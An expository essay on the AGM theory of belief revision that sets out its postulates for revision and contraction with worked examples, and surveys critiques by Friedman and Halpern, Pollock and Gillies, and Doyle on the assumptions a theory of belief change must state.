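# The methodology of belief revision: the AGM framework, its assumptions, and what a theory of belief change must state

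## Belief change and the AGM postulates

Belief revision is the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it receives new information, especially information that contradicts what it already believes. It became a separate subject in the mid-1980s, when work by philosophers and logicians came together with work by computer scientists. Most research on it still builds on the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who presented it in a 1985 paper. In AGM, beliefs are sentences of a formal language, and the theory consists largely of postulates, which are conditions that every rational way of changing a set of beliefs should satisfy.

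Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of the field, illustrate the problem with an example that they adapt from a 2018 book by Fermé and Hansson. Someone holds three beliefs:

- John was born in Portugal.
- Pedro was born in Massaguassú.
- John and Pedro are compatriots.

Together, the three beliefs imply that Massaguassú is in Portugal. Then the person learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. If compatriots are people born in the same country, and no town lies in two countries, the four sentences cannot all be true. To accept the news, the person must give up at least one of the three old beliefs. Pedro may have been born somewhere else, John may not have been born in Portugal, or the two may not be compatriots. A cautious person might give up all three. Logic shows that the four sentences are inconsistent, but it doesn't determine which to give up.

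### Where the model came from

Alchourrón, a philosopher of law in Buenos Aires, met this problem in legislation. When a legislature repeals a norm that also follows from other norms in the code, it has to delete some of those too, and usually more than one set of deletions would work. Carnota and Rodríguez recount in *Carlos Alchourrón y la inteligencia artificial* that Alchourrón raised the question with Makinson, who was on holiday in Argentina in the late 1960s and lectured there on the logic of norms. Makinson's first reaction was that a logician had nothing to contribute, since "the plurality is just an unfortunate fact of life". They later settled on a more modest aim. Logic could not determine which result of a repeal to choose, but there might be general principles that every repeal should satisfy. The AGM framework takes the same approach to belief change.

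Alchourrón and Makinson distinguished three kinds of change to a legal code (Tamargo 2021). A legislator can add a norm, which also adds everything derivable from it. A legislator can also amend the code by adding a norm that conflicts with existing ones and rejecting those. The third kind is derogation, the removal of a norm together with whatever part of the code implies it. By 1982 Alchourrón and Makinson had seen that their treatment did not depend on the sentences being norms, and "derogation" became "contraction".

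Gärdenfors worked on conditionals, sentences of the form "if p, then q", and wanted a foundation for their logic that did not commit him to the existence of possible worlds. To provide one, he wrote down rationality postulates for revision, which with small modifications became the core of the AGM list. In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) took these postulates, generalised the explicit constructions that Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying, and proved that the postulates characterise the generalised constructions.

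The model also drew on earlier work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi posed many of the field's main problems in the 1970s and provided much of its formal framework. Computer scientists needed procedures for updating databases. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems of 1979 recorded which beliefs supported which, so that a program could work out what to withdraw when a support failed. In 1983 Ronald Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Moshe Vardi introduced priorities among the items in a database. A bibliography of such work that Doyle and Philip London published in 1980 already listed about 250 papers.

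### Belief sets, consequence and possible worlds

Lower-case letters such as p and q stand for sentences. The language has the usual connectives: ¬p for "not p", p∧q for "p and q", p∨q for "p or q", p→q for "if p then q", and p↔q for "p if and only if q".

Logic enters through a consequence operator, Cn. For any set of sentences A, Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows from A. AGM leaves open exactly which logic this is, but Cn has to meet three conditions:

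- A ⊆ Cn(A): every sentence in A follows from A.
- If A ⊆ B, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(B): extra premises never destroy a conclusion.
- Cn(Cn(A)) = Cn(A): drawing consequences a second time yields nothing new.

Cn must also include everything that classical propositional logic can derive. Two further standard assumptions are compactness and the deduction theorem. Compactness means that whatever follows from A follows from some finite part of A. The deduction theorem means that q follows from A together with p exactly when p→q follows from A alone.

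A belief set is a set of sentences K that contains all its own consequences, so that K = Cn(K). No one's beliefs contain all their consequences. For example, a person who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* has probably never formed the belief that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it. Levi answered that a belief set contains the sentences an agent is committed to believing, which go beyond the ones it actually believes. On this reading, an agent that fails to draw some consequence has failed to meet a commitment it already had.

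A possible world assigns true or false to every sentence of the language in a way the logic permits. For a belief set K, [K] is the set of worlds in which every sentence in K is true, and [p] is the set of worlds in which p is true. K and [K] carry the same information, because K contains exactly the sentences that are true in every world in [K]. The more an agent believes, the fewer worlds remain in [K]. If K is inconsistent, [K] is empty. Every sentence follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so the only inconsistent belief set is the entire language.

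Let j, m and c stand for the three original beliefs in the opening example (John's birthplace, Pedro's birthplace, compatriots) and b for "Massaguassú is in Brazil". Suppose the language has no other atomic sentences and Cn incorporates the background facts about compatriots and towns. Of the sixteen ways to assign true and false to the four sentences, the background facts exclude only the one in which all four are true, which leaves fifteen worlds. The person's belief set, K = Cn({j, m, c}), holds in just one of these, where j, m and c are true and b is false. So ¬b is in K, whether or not the person has ever thought about Brazil.

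### Expansion, contraction and revision

Expansion, K+p, adds a sentence and removes nothing:

K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p})

In terms of worlds, the agent removes those in which p is false. This works well as long as some worlds remain. In the example none do, because b is false in the only world in [K]. K+b is therefore the whole language, and the person would be committed to every sentence.

Contraction, K÷p, gives up the sentence p and adds nothing, so the result is a belief set that is a subset of K and does not contain p. Because belief sets contain all their consequences, the agent cannot delete p and keep premises that entail it. More worlds become possible, including at least one in which p is false. The agent stops believing p without coming to believe ¬p.

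Revision, K∗p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent. The person in the example needs to revise by b.

The sentence p in each operation is the input. Expansion is explicitly defined, so it has only one possible result. Contraction and revision have no explicit definition. AGM treats each of them as a function that takes a belief set and an input and returns a belief set, and the postulates are conditions on these functions. AGM does not represent time explicitly.

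### The eight postulates for revision

The first six postulates are called basic and the last two supplementary. Friedman and Halpern number them R1 to R8, in the order used here, in *Belief Revision* (2018), a critique of the field that they first presented in 1996.

| | Name | Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, basic | Closure | K∗p = Cn(K∗p) | The result is again a belief set. |
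| R2, basic | Success | p ∈ K∗p | After revising by p, the agent believes p. |
| R3, basic | Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ K+p | The agent acquires no belief that does not follow from its old beliefs and the input together. |
| R4, basic | Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K+p ⊆ K∗p | If the input is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent keeps all of them and draws the consequences. |
| R5, basic | Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K∗p | Only a contradictory input can produce contradictory beliefs. |
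| R6, basic | Extensionality | If p↔q ∈ Cn(∅), then K∗p = K∗q | Logically equivalent inputs have the same effect, however they are worded. |
| R7, supplementary | Superexpansion | K∗(p∧q) ⊆ (K∗p)+q | Revising by p and q together yields nothing beyond what the agent gets by revising by p and then adding q. |
| R8, supplementary | Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K∗p, then (K∗p)+q ⊆ K∗(p∧q) | If q is compatible with the result of revising by p, revising by both together yields at least as much as revising by p and then adding q. |

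Cn(∅), which appears in Extensionality, is the set of logical truths, the sentences that follow from no premises. Some authors state Vacuity as an equation, K∗p = K+p whenever ¬p ∉ K, which is equivalent given Inclusion. Together, Inclusion and Vacuity make revision by a compatible input the same as expansion, so the two operations can differ only when the input contradicts something in K.

When it does, Inclusion and Vacuity place no limit on the result. Inclusion holds automatically, because K+p is then the whole language, and the condition in Vacuity fails. The work falls to Success and Consistency: the agent must believe the input and must not contradict itself. A contradictory input is the limiting case. By Success the agent accepts it and by Closure everything else follows, so the result is the inconsistent belief set. (Whether an agent should accept every input is a disputed matter.)

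The supplementary postulates connect the responses to different inputs. Suppose that q is compatible with K∗p. Then Superexpansion and Subexpansion combine into an equation:

K∗(p∧q) = (K∗p)+q

Suppose the person in the example has no opinion on whether Massaguassú is on the coast, and would still have none after learning that it is in Brazil. Learning "Massaguassú is in Brazil and on the coast" should then leave the person with the same beliefs as learning that it is in Brazil and then simply adding that it is on the coast, because the coastal detail gives no reason to resolve the conflict over John and Pedro differently. If q is incompatible with K∗p, the condition in Subexpansion fails, and Superexpansion holds trivially because its right-hand side is the whole language.

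### The eight postulates for contraction

Several of these share a name with a postulate for revision, because they have a similar purpose, but the conditions are different.

| | Name | Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Closure | K÷p = Cn(K÷p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Basic | Inclusion | K÷p ⊆ K | The agent gains no new beliefs by giving one up. |
| Basic | Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K÷p = K | Giving up something the agent does not believe changes nothing. |
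| Basic | Success | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ K÷p | Unless p is a logical truth, the agent no longer believes it afterwards. |
| Basic | Recovery | K ⊆ (K÷p)+p | If the agent gives up p and then adds it back, all the old beliefs return. |
| Basic | Extensionality | If p↔q ∈ Cn(∅), then K÷p = K÷q | Giving up either of two logically equivalent sentences has the same effect. |
| Supplementary | Conjunctive overlap | (K÷p) ∩ (K÷q) ⊆ K÷(p∧q) | A belief that survives giving up p, and also survives giving up q, survives giving up their conjunction. |
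| Supplementary | Conjunctive inclusion | If p ∉ K÷(p∧q), then K÷(p∧q) ⊆ K÷p | If giving up the conjunction costs the agent its belief in p, it also costs everything that giving up p alone would have cost. |

Success makes an exception for logical truths. Every belief set contains all of them, so no contraction that satisfies Closure can remove one. The other postulates imply that contracting by a logical truth p leaves K unchanged. Adding p to a belief set has no effect, so Recovery reduces to K ⊆ K÷p, and Inclusion gives the converse.

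According to Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, the idea behind both lists is minimal change, which means that the agent should alter its belief set as little as the input permits. Recovery is the main contraction postulate that expresses this idea. Without it, an agent asked to give up one belief could satisfy the other basic postulates by giving up everything except the logical truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports Recovery with an everyday example in which someone who loses and then regains the belief that she has a dollar in her pocket seems to return to her original beliefs.

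Recovery requires every old belief r in K to return when p is added back to K÷p. By the deduction theorem, r follows from K÷p together with p exactly when K÷p contains p→r. So an agent that gives up p may also lose r, but it keeps the conditional "if p, then r" for every r in K. Recovery is the most debated of the sixteen postulates, partly because of the beliefs these conditionals can restore.

The supplementary postulates concern giving up a conjunction. To stop believing p∧q, an agent must stop believing p, q, or both, and it may choose which. If it gives up p, it has in effect contracted by p, so Conjunctive inclusion rules out keeping any belief that contraction by p alone would have removed. Conjunctive overlap requires the agent to keep any belief that would survive contraction by p and would also survive contraction by q, since the agent has no reason to drop such a belief when it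 gives up p∧q.

### The Levi identity

Revision has two tasks, to bring in the new sentence and to keep the result consistent. Expansion handles the first, and contraction can prepare the ground for it. If the agent first gives up ¬p, it can add p without contradiction. This is the Levi identity:

K∗p = (K÷¬p)+p

The order matters because if the agent expanded first and p contradicted K, it would arrive at the inconsistent belief set. There is only one such set, so it would hold no trace of the agent's earlier beliefs, and a later contraction would have no basis for restoring them.

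In the opening example, K∗b = (K÷¬b)+b, so the person must first stop believing that Massaguassú is not in Brazil. Since j, m and c together imply ¬b, the person must also give up at least one of the three. Here are four ways to do this, with the belief set that results from each step.

| What the person gives up | K÷¬b consists of the consequences of | K∗b consists of the consequences of |
|---|---|---|
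| John and Pedro are compatriots (c) | j, m, and "exactly one of c and b is true" | j, m and b, so the two are not compatriots |
| Pedro was born in Massaguassú (m) | j, c, and "exactly one of m and b is true" | j, c and b, so Pedro was born elsewhere in Portugal |
| John was born in Portugal (j) | m, c, and "exactly one of j and b is true" | m, c and b, so both men were born in Brazil |
| All three, for want of a reason to prefer one | "exactly three of j, m, c and b are true" | b, and "exactly two of j, m and c are true" |

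In the first row, after the contraction, the person no longer believes that John and Pedro are compatriots, and does not believe the opposite either. The person still believes that either they are compatriots or Massaguassú is in Brazil, but not both. Adding b then leads the person to reject c. If the report about Brazil had been withdrawn before that second step, and the person had put ¬b back instead, c and the rest of K would have returned, as Recovery requires. In the last row, the person concludes only that one of the three original beliefs is false, without knowing which.

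Many revisions besides these four are possible. When an input contradicts K, the basic postulates allow [K∗p] to be any non-empty set of worlds in which p is true. In the example, b is true in seven of the fifteen worlds. Those seven worlds have 127 non-empty subsets, so 127 belief sets could count as K∗b. At one extreme, the person settles on a single world and has an opinion on everything. At the other, the person believes only b and its consequences. The supplementary postulates do not reduce the number, because they restrict how the response to b relates to the responses to other inputs, not the response to b taken alone. As Aravanis points out, the postulates define the range of rationally acceptable revisions. To pick one, the agent needs something more, such as an ordering of possible worlds by plausibility.

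The Levi identity also explains why the two lists resemble each other. Suppose an operation ÷ satisfies the basic postulates for contraction, and define ∗ from it by the identity. The basic postulates for revision then follow, most of them in a line:

- Closure and Success hold because the last step is an expansion by p.
- Inclusion holds because K÷¬p is part of K, so adding p to it cannot yield more than adding p to K.
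- Vacuity holds because, if ¬p is not in K, contracting by ¬p changes nothing, and K∗p is simply K+p.
- Consistency holds because, if p is consistent, ¬p is not a logical truth. Contraction therefore removes it, and a belief set that does not contain ¬p can take in p without contradiction.
- Extensionality holds because equivalent sentences have equivalent negations, so contraction treats them alike, and so does expansion.

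None of these steps uses Recovery. The supplementary postulates for revision and contraction also correspond. In the standard AGM construction, the revision satisfies Superexpansion exactly when the contraction used to define it satisfies Conjunctive overlap, and Subexpansion exactly when that contraction satisfies Conjunctive inclusion.

One can also take revision as the primitive operation and define contraction from it with the Harper identity, K÷p = K ∩ (K∗¬p). To give up p, the agent keeps those of its beliefs that it would still hold after revising by ¬p. Gärdenfors had started from revision, and Alchourrón and Makinson from contraction. Makinson told Carnota and Rodríguez that the three chose contraction for the 1985 paper "more or less by a vote of two to one".

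### Two consequences of the postulates

Friedman and Halpern draw two conclusions from the revision postulates that bear on much of the later debate. Both have short proofs.

The first concerns an agent that learns something it already believes.

*If K is consistent and p ∈ K, then K∗p = K.*

Since K is consistent and contains p, it does not contain ¬p. Vacuity therefore gives K+p ⊆ K∗p. Inclusion gives K∗p ⊆ K+p, so K∗p = K+p. Since K already contains p and all of K's consequences, adding p changes nothing, so K+p = K. Hence K∗p = K.

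If someone who believes that John was born in Portugal hears it again from a second source, their belief set does not change. This result requires K, the original belief set, to be consistent. The inconsistent belief set contains every sentence, including both p and ¬p, so Vacuity does not apply. If p is consistent, the Consistency postulate requires K∗p to be consistent, so K∗p cannot equal K.

The other result concerns two pieces of information that arrive one after the other.

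*If q is compatible with K∗p, that is, if ¬q ∉ K∗p, then (K∗p)∗q = K∗(p∧q).*

By Closure, K∗p is a belief set, so the agent can revise it again. Since q is compatible with K∗p, Inclusion and Vacuity, applied to K∗p in place of K, give (K∗p)∗q = (K∗p)+q. Superexpansion and Subexpansion give K∗(p∧q) = (K∗p)+q. Therefore, (K∗p)∗q = K∗(p∧q).

The original motivation for the postulates was a single change of belief, but here they constrain a sequence of two. This is because the proof applies the same operation ∗ to K and to K∗p, and assumes that it satisfies the postulates in both cases. As a corollary, if q is compatible with K∗p and p is compatible with K∗q, then learning p and then q has the same result as learning q and then p. Each sequence is equivalent to a single revision by a conjunction, and by Extensionality p∧q and q∧p have the same effect.

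When the second input conflicts with the first result, Vacuity does not apply and the proof fails. Suppose the person in the example responds to the news about Brazil by giving up the belief that John and Pedro are compatriots, as in the first row of the table above, and then learns that they are compatriots after all. Revising the original beliefs once by "Massaguassú is in Brazil, and John and Pedro are compatriots" would have meant accepting both of those sentences and doubting one of the birthplaces. After the two separate revisions, the person must believe that the men are compatriots, but the eight postulates allow the person to drop the belief about Brazil and return to the three original beliefs.

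## What has to be stated before postulates can be judged

Anyone who accepts the eight postulates for revision must also accept what follows from them, including the two results just proved. It is less clear how to decide whether to accept the postulates. Authors have usually stated each postulate, given a sentence or two of English in its favour, and then proved a representation theorem, which shows that the operations satisfying the postulates are exactly those that some explicit construction produces. Friedman and Halpern argue that this may have been reasonable in the early 1980s, when the field was new, but that authors should now also describe what they call the "ontology" or scenario of their theory. This means explaining what it means for the agent to believe something and what status new information has.

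Friedman and Halpern argue that no one can accept or reject a postulate until its author has settled questions such as whether the agent knows that everything it learns is true. In 1995 Daniel Lehmann proposed seven postulates for sequences of revisions and called two of them "secure, i.e., difficult to reject". Under one of these, an agent that learns p and then learns something that entails p must have the same beliefs from then on as if it had learnt only the second. Suppose one witness reports that a getaway car was red, and another reports that it was a red Fiat. If the agent knows every report to be true, the first report adds nothing to the second, and Lehmann's postulate holds. But if the agent becomes surer of a claim when two witnesses agree on it, the first report can still matter later, when someone else insists that the car was blue.

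Sven Ove Hansson, who has contributed many of the field's formal models, made a similar complaint in *Belief revision from an epistemological point of view* (2004). He wrote that formal models developed rapidly in the 1990s without enough philosophical reflection on them or on how they relate to the rest of epistemology.

### Two assumptions in the notation

Friedman and Halpern find two assumptions in the expression K∗p, before any postulate restricts it.

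One assumption is that the result of a revision depends only on the belief set K and the input. Suppose two people each believe that the library is open and that the café next door is open, and a friend tells them that one of the two is closed. The person who was surer about the library concludes that the café is closed, and the person who was surer about the café concludes that the library is closed. Both started with the same belief set, received the same input and responded sensibly, but they now disagree because they differed in how strongly they held their beliefs. An ordinary propositional language has no sentences about strength of belief, so K cannot contain that information. The postulates nevertheless require the agent to behave as if it had an ordering of its beliefs, or of possible worlds, to consult when beliefs conflict.

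A defender of the notation can put the missing information into ∗, so that each person has their own revision operation. Friedman and Halpern accept this, but point out that learning something may change how strongly a person holds their other beliefs, so there is no reason to expect the same ∗ to apply the next time. The proof that (K∗p)∗q = K∗(p∧q) relied on using the same ∗ for both revisions.

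The other assumption is that the agent can learn any sentence of the language, even a contradiction, though it is hard to say what event would count as learning one. Some consistent sentences raise the same difficulty. If an agent is so certain of p that nothing could lead it to accept ¬p, K∗¬p still has a value in the formalism, but that value doesn't describe anything that could happen to the agent. One of the paper's reviewers objected that even the words "learns" and "observes" bias the reader towards a particular picture of revision. Friedman and Halpern kept the words because they are standard, and took the objection as further evidence that the field needed explicit scenarios.

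These assumptions affect even the least disputed postulates. In 1989, Hans Rott described two conditions as "beyond controversy": Success, and the condition that revising a consistent belief set by something already in it changes nothing. Success is plausible if "revising by p" means that the agent has already come to accept p, but much less so if it means that the agent has merely observed something that suggests p. The second condition concerns only the belief set. Someone who hears again that the library is open may become surer of it, which changes their belief state but not their belief set. They may then respond differently when they next learn that either the library or the café is closed.

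### A checklist

Friedman and Halpern require a scenario to specify what the agent's belief state is, what the agent can observe, what status the observations have, and how the agent revises the state. They also stress the choice of language. In their own formal model, they also explicitly assume that the world does not change while the agent is learning about it and that the agent remembers everything it has observed. They do not ask whose beliefs the theory is about. That question comes first in the table below because it affects what kind of requirement a postulate is.

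| What to state | Some possible answers | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose beliefs, and how idealised | A perfect reasoner, a person, a database, a legal code | Closure, Consistency, Extensionality |
| What the belief state is | A belief set, a belief base, a ranking of worlds | Whether K and p determine K∗p; Recovery |
| Which language | Sentences about the world only, or also conditionals and sentences about the agent's own beliefs | Vacuity for revision; Inclusion for contraction |
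| What the agent can learn, and with what standing | Known truths, firm beliefs, reports that may be false | Success |
| Whether the world may change | It stays fixed, or changes between inputs | Vacuity for revision |
| What the agent remembers | Its present beliefs only, part of their history, every input | Postulates for repeated revision |
| How the agent revises the state | By a rule that returns a belief set, or one that returns a complete belief state | What happens at the next revision |

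Friedman and Halpern deliberately leave open how detailed the answers must be. Their practical test is whether a reader could use the description to check the postulates. Even the scenario in Gärdenfors's 1988 book *Knowledge in Flux*, which they regard as far better developed than most, falls short of that test. In it, a belief set contains the sentences that the agent accepts as true, and the agent revises only by sentences that it has come to accept. The scenario does not specify how firmly the agent accepts each sentence, so it does not determine a single revised belief set in the case of the library and the café.

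### Logical omniscience

Critics object that Closure makes the agent logically omniscient, because the agent already believes every theorem that follows from the axioms it accepts. Levi replies that a belief set records the agent's commitments. Gärdenfors also presented belief sets as an idealisation, and described a rational state of belief as one "in equilibrium under all forces of internal criticism" (quoted in Pollock and Gillies, *Belief Revision and Epistemology*).

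If K records a person's commitments, as it does on Levi's reading, Closure and Extensionality are easy to defend, because accepting premises commits a person to their consequences and logically equivalent sentences carry the same commitments. But a theory of commitments leaves out some of what people ordinarily call changes of belief. When a mathematician proves a theorem from axioms she already accepted, she comes to believe something new, but her commitments stay the same, so K has not changed and no AGM operation has taken place.

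Levi's reply works less well for people whose beliefs conflict than for people who haven't finished reasoning. Suppose the person in the opening example reads that Massaguassú is in Brazil, believes it, and never notices the conflict with the three beliefs about John and Pedro. Someone else has an unnoticed contradiction in their beliefs about train times. On Levi's reading, each is committed to every sentence, so both have the same belief set. A revision operation that takes only a belief set and an input must then give both of them the same beliefs after the next input, although the first may be reliable about trains and the second about Brazil.

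Pollock and Gillies, who reject most of AGM, adopt a similar idealisation. They represent the agent's reasoning so far as an inference graph, G, which records its perceptions, the conclusions it has drawn from them, and which conclusions defeat which inferences. Adding everything the agent could infer in one more step gives a larger graph, and repeating this without end gives G_ω, the result of all possible reasoning from the agent's present perceptions. A proposition is justified if it is undefeated relative to G, and warranted if it is undefeated relative to G_ω. The set of warranted propositions contains its consequences, but the set of justified beliefs need not, and may even be inconsistent. Pollock and Gillies conclude that a theory of revision should be about warrant, because unfinished reasoning can be incoherent in too many ways for a mathematical theory to describe.

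### Agents with limited resources

Some authors have instead built the limits into the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Gilbert Harman with a set of rationality principles for such agents in 1986, and Renata Wassermann (1999) and Natasha Alechina (2006), among others, with models of how they change their beliefs. A common step is to replace the infinite belief set with a finite belief base, but this does not make revision easy. According to Almeida and Casals, AGM revision is in general co-NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to finish in polynomial time, that is, in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

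Practical systems therefore approximate, and an approximation can violate the postulates. Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, suggests that when a revision satisfying the AGM postulates would take too long to compute, a program might remove only the inconsistencies that are easy to find. Such a program violates Consistency. Even if the full list of postulates is right for a perfect reasoner, a limited agent should not be judged by how many of them it satisfies. An agent that cannot find all its contradictions is better off violating Closure as well, because if it drew every consequence of its beliefs, it would believe everything.

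### People, databases and legal codes

Closure, Consistency and Extensionality are nearly part of what it means to be a perfect reasoner, and most of the debate about such reasoners concerns Success and Recovery. Other kinds of agents raise different problems.

Someone may react differently to "the meeting is not both on Monday and in London" and "if the meeting is on Monday, it is not in London", contrary to Extensionality, because people fail to notice that sentences are equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, contrary to Success for contraction, real people also have beliefs other than logical truths that nothing could make them abandon. Whether these are failures of rationality depends on how demanding the theory is allowed to be.

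In a database, Closure can apply to the answers the system can derive, while the stored records stay finite. Success becomes a design decision about whose entries the system should accept, rather than a claim about evidence. Consistency is desirable, but as Almeida and Casals point out, checking a large knowledge base as a whole takes a lot of computation, and a local edit can create an unnoticed conflict elsewhere.

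Legal codes were the original application, and Closure suits them well, because a code can require something that no lawyer has yet worked out. Success also has a clear basis in the legislature's authority to enact and repeal laws. Other parts of the model fit less well. A court facing two conflicting norms may set one aside for the case before it and leave both in the code, so a usable code need not be consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that authors who apply AGM to norms have had to modify it extensively. In 2010, for instance, Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo added an explicit representation of time to handle laws that apply retroactively.

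### Evidence about how people revise

Even if the theory is about people, the most natural experiment would not test the AGM postulates, because it would examine which belief people give up, and the postulates do not determine that. Suppose psychologists give people a general rule, a particular fact and the conclusion that follows from the two, then tell them that the conclusion is false and ask what they would give up. If most people gave up the rule, this would count against Gärdenfors's suggestion that people should generally keep laws of nature and give up single facts, since laws explain more. It would not conflict with any AGM postulate.

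To test the postulates, an experimenter would have to compare the same person's responses to related inputs. Superexpansion and Subexpansion, for example, relate what someone believes after learning p to what they would have believed after learning p and q together. If people often violated these postulates, a defender of AGM could still say that it describes how an ideal agent should reason, not how people do. Almeida and Casals draw this distinction between competence, which a normative theory describes, and the performance of agents with limited computing power.

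That reply is good when people withdraw their answers once someone explains how they conflict with the postulate, but weaker when people understand the postulate and stand by their answers. The support for many postulates is that they seem obviously right when stated in plain English. If careful people don't find a postulate right in a concrete case, this counts against that support, though they and the theorist may have different scenarios in mind.

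### What an implementation has to specify

A programmer implementing belief revision has to define the belief state precisely. Almeida and Casals describe four requirements for an implementation. Its designers should know which postulates it will satisfy or approximate, and under what conditions. They also need algorithms, a representation of beliefs that allows both efficient computation and sound revision, and an architecture that connects the revising component to the rest of the system.

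Designers must also decide where the agent's preferences come from. AGM requires a selection function or an ordering of beliefs to choose among possible revisions, but offers little guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts. According to Almeida and Casals, this part of existing systems remains largely ad hoc. They give Doyle's truth maintenance systems as an example. To stop such a system from deriving p, a program can use the system's records of support to find the minimal sets of stored beliefs that entail p, then remove at least one belief from each. The records show how the program inferred a belief but not how much it is worth keeping, so they don't determine which one to remove. The designer has to add a rule, such as making beliefs with more or stronger justifications harder to give up, or take a ranking from the user.

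None of the four requirements covers how much priority new information should get or whether the world may change, but the finished program will depend on an assumption about each. For example, a program that always stores its latest input gives that input priority over everything it already holds, even if its designer never considered how reliable the source is.

### Deriving revision from a theory of knowledge

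Pollock and Gillies think that starting from postulates is backwards. They start with a detailed theory of how reasoning justifies beliefs, which Pollock had implemented in an AI system called OSCAR, and work out what it implies for revision. In this theory, reasoning starts from percepts, such as something's looking red. A percept gives the agent a defeasible reason for a belief, one that further information can defeat. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the conclusion. For example, if red lights are shining on an object, its looking red is no longer a good reason to think it is red, although it may well be.

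On this account, new information arrives as a percept and not as a sentence added to a belief set. Pollock and Gillies consider several ways of defining K∗p in these terms:

- K∗p could be the result of adding a percept that p. Success then fails. A person who seems to see pink elephants, but knows that they are hallucinating, does not come to believe that there are elephants.
- They could restrict the definition to cases in which nothing defeats the step from the percept to p. This saves Success, but K∗p is then undefined for some combinations of K and p.
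- They could add any evidence that makes it reasonable to believe p. But different evidence for p supports different further beliefs, so there is no single K∗p.
- They could keep only what all those results have in common. This removes far too much. For any old belief q that is not a logical truth, one way to obtain evidence for p is to obtain evidence for ¬q and for ¬q→p, and the agent then loses q.

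Pollock and Gillies propose adding a complete argument for p, starting from percepts. Even then, two agents with the same warranted beliefs can end up with different warranted beliefs if their support for the original ones differs in strength. So Pollock and Gillies take the belief state to be the whole inference graph. Like Friedman and Halpern, they conclude that a belief set leaves out too much, but they argue for it differently.

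Pollock and Gillies reject Vacuity, among other postulates. Suppose someone believes that an object is red because it looks red, and has no opinion about the lighting. They then learn that red lights are shining on it. This is compatible with everything they believe, so Vacuity requires them to keep believing that the object is red, even though they have lost their reason to. Pollock and Gillies replace Vacuity with a weaker principle, on which all the old beliefs survive if the new argument does not make it possible to construct any new defeaters.

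A defender of Vacuity can reply that this person did have an opinion about the lighting. By relying on how the object looked, they took for granted that no misleading light was shining on it, and the news contradicted that. If taking something for granted in this way counts as being committed to it, the input conflicts with K and Vacuity does not apply. Pollock and Gillies need not agree, because the person may have no argument that the lighting is normal, and a proposition without an argument is not warranted. Vacuity cannot settle this disagreement, which is about what a belief set contains.

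A theory of revision derived this way is only as secure as the theory of knowledge it comes from. Pollock and Gillies assume, for example, that an argument is as strong as its weakest step, and they mention that Pollock had proposed an alternative elsewhere. The method also suits an agent that perceives and reasons, but not a legal code, which has no percepts to start from.

### Judging revisions by preference

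Doyle takes a standard of rationality from economics. A rational agent has a complete and transitive ranking of its options and chooses one that is at least as good as any other. When it contracts K by p, its options are the belief sets that are subsets of K and do not contain p. Several may tie for best, so the agent may have more than one rational choice.

Doyle argues that AGM already depends on preferences of this kind. Logic gives no reason to keep as many old beliefs as possible. Gärdenfors's reason was that beliefs are useful and take effort to acquire, which is an economic consideration. If that counts, so should the time it takes to compute beliefs and the harm that comes from having some of them. Doyle's example of such harm is Winston Smith in Orwell's *1984*, who would be better off without some of his knowledge because he will be tortured if he reveals it.

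Doyle shows that if the agent's preferences are unrestricted, only three of the eight contraction postulates are guaranteed: Closure, Inclusion and Success. An agent that would rather not believe q can violate Vacuity by dropping q when it contracts by some p that it does not believe. If it believes both p and q and has to give up p, it can violate Recovery by discarding q as well, so that adding p back does not restore q.

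Doyle also states that all eight hold if believing more is always better. (The proof needs "better" to be strict and ties to be broken in a fixed way. An agent that is indifferent between all belief sets satisfies the condition as Doyle words it, but could choose any of them.) The condition makes explicit a value judgement that the postulates leave unstated. Even someone who cares only about the truth might reject that judgement, since more beliefs mean more chances to be wrong. The objection therefore applies even if, as a defender could say, only epistemic preferences should count and Winston Smith's fear of torture is irrelevant to what he should believe.

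An agent that always prefers to believe more also behaves strangely if it revises by first contracting and then expanding. It ends up with an opinion on everything after any input that contradicts its beliefs. In the opening example, it would choose only one of the seven worlds in which Massaguassú is in Brazil. The standard AGM construction avoids this by taking several of the best options and keeping only what they have in common. Doyle objects that the result is usually not itself one of the best options, so an economically rational agent would not choose it.

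The economic approach has its own difficulty with preferences. In practice an agent has several partial criteria: it may prefer beliefs that are more specific, more recent, more probable, or from a source with more authority. These can conflict, and each leaves some pairs of options unranked. Doyle draws on a theorem that he proved with Michael Wellman, adapted from Kenneth Arrow's result about voting. When there are more than two options, no general method of combining such criteria into one ranking can satisfy five conditions together:

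- The method works for any set of partial criteria and produces a transitive ranking.
- If some criterion prefers one option to another and no criterion prefers the reverse, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion always decides.
- If any criterion ranks two options, the overall ranking does too.

A designer can avoid this problem by ranking the criteria in a fixed order of priority, so that the first criterion decides unless it favors neither option. This violates the fourth condition, and Doyle expects such orders to need continual adjustment by hand. The designer can also allow only certain kinds of preference, which again requires saying more about the agent.

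### The case for starting with postulates

Postulates are useful because they do not depend on how a system works inside. Almeida and Casals call the operations they define "black boxes", whose behaviour a theorist can specify separately from the mechanism. Before AGM, most models of belief change were tied to a particular way of representing beliefs, which made them hard to compare. With a shared list of postulates, a designer can ask which ones any program satisfies. A theorem that uses only the postulates also holds for every agent that satisfies them, whether a person, a database or a system not yet built.

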